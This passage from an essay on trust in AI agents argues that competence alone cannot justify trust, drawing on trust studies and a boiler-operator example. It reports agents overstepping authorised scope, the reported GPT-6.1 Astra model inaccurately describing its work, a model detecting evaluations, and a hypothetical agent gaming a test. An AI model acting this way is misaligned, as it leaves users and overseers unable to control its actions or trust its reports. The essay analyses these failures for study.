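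That result supports the competence view, because people seem to have accepted that the robot meant well without becoming more willing to rely on it. It may also reflect a difference in the strength of the evidence. Participants could watch the robot make a decision but were only told its intent, and most people would find a guard's conduct more informative than a statement of its purpose.

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, Kevin McKee, Xuechunzi Bai and Susan Fiske had 501 people play a game called Coins with AI agents and judge the agents' intentions from their behaviour. Players gain by collecting coins but can harm the other player by taking coins of the wrong colour. Social psychologists use "warmth" for the impression that someone means well, and "competence" for the impression that they can act on their intentions. Participants' impressions of warmth and competence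 predicted which agents they preferred, even after accounting for how well the game had gone. These impressions were also a better predictor than the scores of whether people chose to play with an agent again or play alone.

These findings are evidence against substituting objective performance for people's opinions. They are weaker evidence against the strong thesis, because competence was one of the two impressions that improved the prediction. An agent that leaves its partner's coins alone also raises the partner's score, so even the objective measure partly reflects how considerate the agent is.

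### Support for the competence view

Some researchers have looked for the influence of benevolence and found little. Atkinson (2015), in *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, describes a three-year project for the US Air Force. He surveyed experts and decision-makers who worked with autonomous systems, asking them to rate the importance of 28 qualities. They rated being able to achieve the desired results and not causing harm highest. Atkinson concluded that competence, predictability, openness and safety, known from studies of trust between people, also apply to autonomous systems.

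Although this project was about benevolence, it produced a list much like Sheridan's from 1988. But all 28 qualities came from those four groups, so participants could not have rated benevolence as important even if they thought it was. Their ratings also did not correlate significantly with their choices between a person and an autonomous system in six specific scenarios. Those choices depended on different qualities in different scenarios, as well as on personality and tolerance for risk. If experts can't say what guides their own decisions, a survey of the qualities they consider important is weak evidence for or against the competence view.

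Atkinson also designed an experiment to test whether people in a simulated warehouse disaster would be more willing to accept a robot's help if they thought it was benevolent. The project ended before he had completed the trials. His analysis suggests one reason why benevolence may be harder to see in a machine. People are more confident that someone is benevolent when that person acts against his own interests, as a firefighter does by entering a burning building. A robot entering the same building is weaker evidence of benevolence, unless people think the robot has something to lose.

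Other researchers have left benevolence out from the start. Detweiler and Broekens, in *Trust in Online Technology*, propose a formula for how much trust a person needs in order to depend on someone else:

T = G(1 − C)((1 − A) + (1 − B)) − D

G is the importance of the goal, C is the person's control over the other party, A and B are the other party's perceived ability and benevolence, and D is the person's general tendency to trust. The researchers drop benevolence when they apply the model to technology, because technology has no intentions. They tested this version with a website that claimed to offer software for investing people's money. Perceived ability and trust correlated at 0.61, which seems to support competence as a basis for trust, but only 26 people completed the survey, and the attempts to vary the software's apparent ability and the user's control had no significant effect.

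Investment software is a poor example for a model that omits benevolence, because the company that chose which funds it recommends certainly has intentions, even if the software has none. Suppose that G is 1, C is 0.5, A is 0.9, B is 0.2 and D is 0. Under the full formula, the investor needs 0.45 units of trust, 0.40 of which come from doubts about benevolence. Without the benevolence term, she needs only 0.05.

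Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) provide better evidence for the competence view in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 people how far they thought a language model had mental states, including intelligence, emotions and consciousness. Participants then made decisions and could revise them after receiving the model's advice. Those who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it more capable of experiences such as emotion took it less often. The researchers also found strong evidence against a positive link between believing the model was conscious and taking its advice.

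People can therefore believe that a machine has a mind without trusting it more. Their trust seems to depend on whether they think that mind suits the job. This undermines the idea that people will trust a machine more whenever it seems more human. It is weaker evidence about inferred intention, because someone can have feelings without meaning well. Taking advice is also a form of reliance, and participants had little reason to suspect that the model was trying to make them choose badly.

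### Different systems, different grounds for trust

Whether performance or morality matters more for trust probably depends on the system. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and conclude that both affect trust. They cite a preprint on 20 AI systems in which performance was the better indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. They also report a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust more strongly for algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots.

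This would explain why the pasteurisation experiments found so much support for competence. Everyone agreed on what the pump was for, as people mostly agree on what a map is for. People disagree much more about what an autonomous weapon should do, and Everett and colleagues note that many strongly distrust such weapons even though they could be more efficient than soldiers. The strong thesis might therefore be nearly true of pumps but false of weapons. However, some of what is called distrust here may be moral disapproval, since someone who opposes military strikes has no reason to welcome a weapon that is better at them.

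"Morality" also covers beliefs that can affect trust in opposite ways. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars more when the cars protect their passengers than when they protect pedestrians. They also report that people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. A passenger may trust such a car for its goodwill towards her while recognising that it treats everyone else worse, and a single score for moral trust would not separate these two beliefs.

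## Systems that act on what they think the user wants

A boiler controller works towards a number that the operator has set on a dial, so it doesn't have to work out what she wants. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps, often with other software. Its user might type "get the boiler ready for Thursday's inspection", which leaves open what counts as ready, how much she is willing to spend, and whether the boiler can be out of use on Wednesday. The agent has to settle these questions before it can choose its first step.

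Inferred user intent is what a system infers that its user wants, beyond the literal instruction. In the experiments with drones and robots, people inferred a machine's aims. An agent also has to infer its user's aims.

*Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents* (Schwartz, Yaeli and Shlomov, 2023) described this change as it was beginning. New programs such as AutoGPT could take a high-level objective, divide it into smaller tasks and use online services to complete them. Some of these tasks were open-ended, with no criteria set in advance for judging whether the agent had done them properly, so it was hard to define a success rate for them, let alone measure one.

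*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes the model as filling routine gaps in a request from context and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the model can continue with other parts of the job while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on assumptions where that seems appropriate, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. The model has to judge which gaps are routine and which decisions are consequential, so even following the rule about when to ask depends on how well it understands what the user wants.

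### Misreading, overstepping and pursuing something else

Suppose the operator expects an efficiency test on Thursday, with the boiler at full load. She wants to save fuel all year. She has told the agent it may read the records and draft orders but must not buy anything.

The agent might misread her, assuming that the inspector is coming to check the inside of the boiler, and schedule a shutdown for Wednesday night so that the boiler is cold. Or it might understand exactly what she wants but exceed its permission, by finding a worn valve in the records and buying what may well be the right replacement for £2,000.

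The system might also pursue a different aim. It understands what she wants and buys nothing, but its choices favour a good test result over an efficient boiler, so it tunes the burner for the one-hour test and leaves it wasting fuel for the rest of the year. "Aim" here means the result that a system's choices actually favour. A system can have an aim in this sense without being conscious or wanting anything.

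These failures need different remedies. A single question to the operator would have cleared up the misreading. It would not have prevented the purchase, because the agent already knew the rule, but a lock on the company's account would have. Neither remedy would have helped with the burner, a problem the operator could discover only by checking the fuel bills for the weeks between tests.

It can be hard to tell from outside which failure has occurred. If an agent buys a valve, the operator sees the same invoice whether it disregarded her rule or took the rule to cover only large purchases. The invoice would also be the same if the agent had lost track of the rule. OpenAI reports that its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and lost track of the original constraints. If the operator wrote "the valve looks worn, please sort it out", such a model might buy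 one because it no longer took account of her rule.

### The argument from aims

The case against relying on competence alone has three premises:

1. What such a system does depends on the aim it adopts as well as on its skill.
2. A record of success on past tasks is weak evidence about the aim it will adopt in new ones.
3. Skill makes a wrong aim more costly.

If all three are true, competence alone cannot justify trust in the system. This conclusion is about when trust is reasonable, so it doesn't show that people's trust actually responds to an agent's aims. People might trust an agent for its skill alone, and the argument would then imply only that they were making a mistake.

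The first premise is hard to dispute. Two equally skilled agents will do very different things to the boiler if one is preparing it for a cold inspection and the other for a test at full load. Xie and colleagues' cautious and bold drones likewise had the same ability but flew to different places. A controller has an aim too, but the operator sets it and can read it off the dial. She has no such display of an agent's aim, and the general purpose its maker gave it, such as helping users with their work, doesn't determine what it will do with a particular request.

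The second premise rests on the fact that different aims often lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the agent has prepared the boiler for ten earlier tests and the boiler passed every time. If a skilled agent gets a pass 95 per cent of the time and an unskilled one 70 per cent, ten passes in a row are about 21 times as likely from the skilled agent (0.95¹⁰ / 0.70¹⁰), so the operator has learned a lot about the agent's skill. But an agent that aims at an efficient boiler and one that aims at a good test result might both get a pass 95 per cent of the time. Ten passes are then equally likely from either, so she should be as unsure about the agent's aim as she was before the first test.

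Weak evidence is still evidence. The fuel bills between tests would distinguish the two aims, and an operator who gives an agent the same job every week will see many such signs. The premise matters most for tasks unlike those in the record. Such tasks keep coming up because agents' growing time horizons let people give them longer and more varied work.

Some direct evidence comes from simulated work in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 combinations of nine AI models and the software that runs them as agents. Each of the ten scenarios lasted seven to ten simulated days and had three versions of a simulated user, which differed in how far they wanted the agent to go with each task. The agent could prepare material in the background, suggest a change for the user to review, or make the change without further confirmation.

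The researchers scored how well an agent met the user's needs and, separately, how often it went exactly as far as that user wanted. The two scores correlated at only 0.34, so the first accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best task score, 65.1 out of 100, but it matched the user's preference only 52.4 per cent of the time. The other models matched it between 39 and 51 per cent of the time. An agent that chose among the three levels at random would match it about 33 per cent of the time, assuming that only exact matches counted.

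More reasoning did not close the gap between task skill and trust. When Oh and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from none to the highest setting, its task score rose from 50.0 to 58.9, while its trust scores levelled off. Skill and trust were still related, since the larger models in each family did better than the smaller ones on every measure. The test also had only ten scenarios, and a mismatch may mean that the agent was too timid rather than too bold. The scores are therefore better evidence that skill and respect for limits can diverge than that they usually do.

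The third premise is easiest to see with numbers. In this illustrative example, c is the agent's skill, or the probability that it achieves whatever it aims at, and p is the probability that it has the right aim. The user gains 10 if the agent achieves the right aim and loses 50 if it achieves a wrong one. If it achieves nothing, she neither gains nor loses. The expected value of using the agent is

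c(10p − 50(1 − p))

The part in the outer brackets is 4 when p is 0.9 and −2 when p is 0.8. It is zero when p is 5/6. Skill multiplies it, so more skill helps in the first case and hurts in the second:

| Probability of the right aim | Expected value at skill 0.5 | Expected value at skill 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

The turning point comes at p = L / (G + L), where p is the chance that the agent has the right aim, G is the gain if it does and L is the loss if it doesn't. The agent needs an even chance of having the right aim when L equals G, and a chance of about 99 per cent when L is 100 times G.

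A user who knew p would never be worse off for being offered a more skilled agent, since she could refuse it whenever the expected value of using it was negative. A user who can see c but not p is at risk if she gives the agent control of the boiler because she has watched it do difficult things well.

The example leaves out the harm from failed attempts and the user's ability to check the agent's plans, both of which matter in practice. If the user loses 5 on every failed attempt, the turning point drops from 5/6 to 3/4, because a more skilled agent now causes fewer of these losses as well as being more likely to achieve a wrong aim. If the user catches half of the wrong plans before they do harm, the expected value at p = 0.8 goes from negative to c(8 − 5), or 3c. Checking takes her time, and it works only if the agent stops to ask her.

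### Trust or reliance

Some philosophers would say that the argument isn't about trust. If automation lacks intentionality, as Lee and See held, perhaps people can only rely on it, as they rely on a bridge. Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes trust from reliance by whether a failure can be a betrayal rather than just a disappointment. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so regularly that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

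Baltes and colleagues summarise three requirements that the philosopher Carolyn McLeod found in the literature on trust. The person who trusts must be vulnerable to betrayal, and must rely on the other party to be both competent and willing. A boiler controller can be competent, but it is hard to see how it could betray anyone or be willing to do anything. In 2020 Mark Ryan argued that the same is true of AI systems, because they have no feelings towards anyone and cannot bear responsibility. He thinks what people call trust in AI is a form of reliance. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI, went further and considered "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense.

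Other definitions require less of the machine. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who worked on trust between software agents in the 1990s, treated trust as a mental state of the truster that includes the beliefs that the other party can do what is needed and is disposed to do it. Alon Jacovi and colleagues (2021) defined trust in AI as a vulnerable user's belief that the system will keep to an explicit or implicit contract. Neither these definitions nor Lee and See's require the system to have feelings.

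Philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance have a point about blame. An agent that buys a valve against instructions can't owe the operator an apology, though the company that trained it perhaps can. But replacing "trust" with "reliance" in the argument from aims changes none of its premises. People can rely on a bridge without thinking about aims because it doesn't choose where to take them, but whether it is wise to rely on the agent still depends on p.

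The distinction also affects how we describe a user who checks everything. As Baltes and colleagues explain, some philosophers hold that people cannot be betrayed by someone they are monitoring, and so are not really trusting him. On this view, an operator who approved each of the agent's steps would not be trusting it. That seems right. She inspects each plan instead of estimating p, which works well as long as she has the time and can tell a good plan from a bad one.

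A user who can't check everything an agent does needs evidence beyond the agent's record. Baltes and colleagues cite Manzini and others, who argue that trust in an AI assistant requires evidence about its design, its developer's practices and outside oversight. Some of this evidence concerns the agent's skill. But a developer's account of what it rewarded the agent for during training, or an outside auditor's search for cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions, bears on the agent's aims in a way that a record of passed tests does not.

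### Reading intent as a skill

One can also accept all three premises and still think that competence justifies trust, if one counts working out what someone wants as a competence. Schwartz and colleagues included it under reliability, where they listed an agent's ability to recognise that the user's intent belongs to a known and approved task, and to match the things she mentions to the right items in her workspace.

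This is correct about misreading. An agent that prepares for the wrong kind of inspection is bad at its job, and developers can measure how often this happens and train models to do better. The point also weakens the numerical example, which treated skill and the probability of the right aim as independent. If better models also read people better, an improvement might raise both c, from 0.5 to 0.9, and p, from 0.8 to 0.9. The expected value would rise from −1 to 3.6, and the user would be right to welcome the more skilled agent.

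But understanding what someone wants is different from acting on it. A financial adviser who means to rob his client needs to understand her wishes unusually well. An agent that understands the user perfectly can still overstep or pursue something else, so better understanding won't necessarily prevent these failures. One could widen "competence" to cover them, but then the claim that competence justifies trust would be true by definition.

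If an operator could predict what the agent would do with every request, including when it would exceed its permission, she would not need a theory of its aims. But she cannot learn to predict its response to a new kind of request as Muir's operators learned to predict a pump, by watching it do the same thing many times. People predict conduct in new situations largely from what they think someone is trying to do, so in these cases prediction depends partly on beliefs about the agent's aims.

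Predictability also doesn't make an agent fit for a job. Suppose an agent always buys the parts it thinks the boiler needs, whatever its instructions. The operator can use it safely by locking the company's account, much as the user of the fog aid takes over in fog, but she is then trusting the lock rather than the agent. If she had to give the agent access to the account, its perfect predictability would be a reason not to use it, because she would know that it would buy parts even if she told it not to.

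The competence view survives only as the claim that a user who correctly forecasts everything an agent will do, including the aims it will adopt and the limits it will ignore, has all she needs to decide whether to rely on it. That claim is plausible, but it is much broader than the one the pasteurisation experiments supported, and a user can't get those forecasts from a success rate.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

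OpenAI's Astra models show that greater skill can come with either better or worse respect for limits. The company reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved in both skill and respect for limits. In one of its tests, models faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they fit the hopeful view that a more capable model is also more obedient.

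OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended in tests to go beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back for further instructions. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

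According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

The same difficulty arises in the boiler house, where the operator wants the agent to persist when a supplier's website is down or a part number is missing from the records, but to stop at the rule against buying anything. All of these can keep the agent from finishing the job, and an agent trained to persist may treat the rule as another problem to get around. The reports describe overstepping, but they don't establish whether GPT-6.1 Astra misjudged its limits or recognised them and exceeded them anyway.

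The model's inaccurate accounts of its work may matter as much as its overstepping. In the numerical example, checking turned a bad bet into a good one, but an operator who checks by reading the agent's report will miss any purchase the report leaves out. The inaccurate accounts made the model less trustworthy, but they would also have made this harder for users to notice, so their trust could have stayed high.

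This case supports the view that a more capable model can deserve less trust. It provides no evidence about user psychology, however, because the decision was the developer's and the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was also under growing scrutiny after several security incidents, so its decision may have reflected more than the test results.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for users' hardest projects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety findings that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving work as an agent, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI therefore seems to have undone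 most of the regression in scope, but the problem of incomplete reports remained.

OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being evaluated, which strengthens the second premise. If a model can distinguish a test from real work, good test results are weaker evidence of what it will do for a customer, even when the test and the customer's task look alike to the test's designers.

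### How users respond to agents that act unasked

Research on how people's trust responds to agents like these has only just begun. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a study in which people tried commercial agents, including OpenAI's Operator. Many had trouble understanding what the agents were doing and why. When Operator needed a user to sign in to Google Slides, it asked the user to "take over", and some people thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves.

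Several participants were also unwilling to hand over tasks they preferred to do themselves. One was still wondering whether to choose "one that looks out on the plaza", so the agent could hardly have known what that user wanted. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* concludes that overeager agents can reduce trust when they start tasks that depend on personal preferences without confirming what the user wants. Such an agent might finish the task quickly and competently but still make the wrong choice.

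Few people have used an agent long enough to learn its habits, as the boiler operator did with her controller. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes a study of how 20 users adjusted their trust in an agent called OpenClaw to the privacy, stakes and reversibility of a task. All of them had used ChatGPT. Twelve had tried a tool that acts on a user's behalf, most of them only a few times, and nobody had used an agent that could take as many kinds of action as OpenClaw. Even users who know AI well may therefore have to decide how much to delegate before they have seen much of how the agent behaves.

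Oh and colleagues tested AI models and also asked 30 students and professionals familiar with AI agents to review 14 scenarios, four of which were logs of an agent's work over a simulated week. In one log, a user taking a language class told the agent on the first day to get confirmation before adding any review session or reminder to the calendar. On the second day, the agent proposed a 15-minute session, waited for approval and booked it. The user repeated the rule on the third day. On the fourth, the agent booked another session and a reminder without asking, then reported what it had done. The time slot was free, nothing else in the calendar changed, and the session covered the right material.

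The user had stated the rule twice, so the agent can't have misread her in any ordinary sense. It overstepped without causing any harm. Across the logs, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's limits, and rose by an average of only 1.27 points when an agent started respecting them again. One participant saw no major harm in the outcome but wrote that "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

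Whether the fall in trust counts against the strong competence thesis depends on what the agent's task was. If the task was to book suitable sessions, the agent did it equally well on both days, so the fall counts against the thesis. If the task was to book sessions after getting confirmation, the agent failed on the fourth day, so the fall is consistent with the thesis. The second description is closer to what the user said, but it reconciles the fall with the thesis only by counting respect for her wishes as performance.

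In logs where the agent respected the user's limits, then broke them, then respected them again, participants rated its final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness, but their trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end. Since they approved of the final action, their trust must have reflected something besides the quality of the agent's latest work. The simplest explanation is that they expected it to overstep again. Harmless errors also lowered trust in Muir and Moray's pump, but the concern with a pump is its accuracy, while the concern with the calendar agent is what it will treat as permitted.

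People also cared about when an agent worked. Only 26.7 per cent of responses accepted correct help that competed with what the user was doing at the time, for instance by using the same computers, while 97.8 per cent accepted help prepared overnight, even though it would need correcting the next morning. These figures measure acceptance, not trust, since a busy person may turn down help from an agent she trusts completely.

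Participants also preferred the correct action or answer in 92.2 per cent of comparisons. When two agents' work was equally good, they chose the one that respected the user's limits 88.3 per cent of the time. We can't judge from these figures which quality matters more, because each comparison varied only one of them, but they suggest that few people regard respect for their limits as a mere courtesy.

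An obvious weakness of the study is that participants were reading about someone else's calendar, so they had nothing to gain or lose from an unauthorised booking. A busy person whose own agent had booked a useful session might be briefly annoyed and then glad. Asking participants to rate their trust at three points in each log may also have drawn their attention to the changes the researchers had inserted.

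Oh and colleagues used two language models to estimate users' trust in the simulated runs, and the models' ratings were quite different from people's. The models' trust ratings correlated with the agents' task scores at 0.70. They rated the agent Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.60 out of 5 for perceived technical competence, one of the five components of their trust score, although it matched users' preferences about half the time. The comparison is rough because the models and the participants rated different material, but the models' ratings seem to fit the competence thesis much better than the participants' do. A developer who relied on such models could easily overestimate how much users would trust an agent that oversteps.

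Users also differ in what they count as overstepping. According to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, some people treat an agent as a partner to think with, others as a tool for carrying out instructions. A booking the user didn't ask for might please someone who wants an agent to show initiative and offend someone who wants to make every decision herself. If their trust moved in opposite directions, the average would hardly change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would miss both effects.
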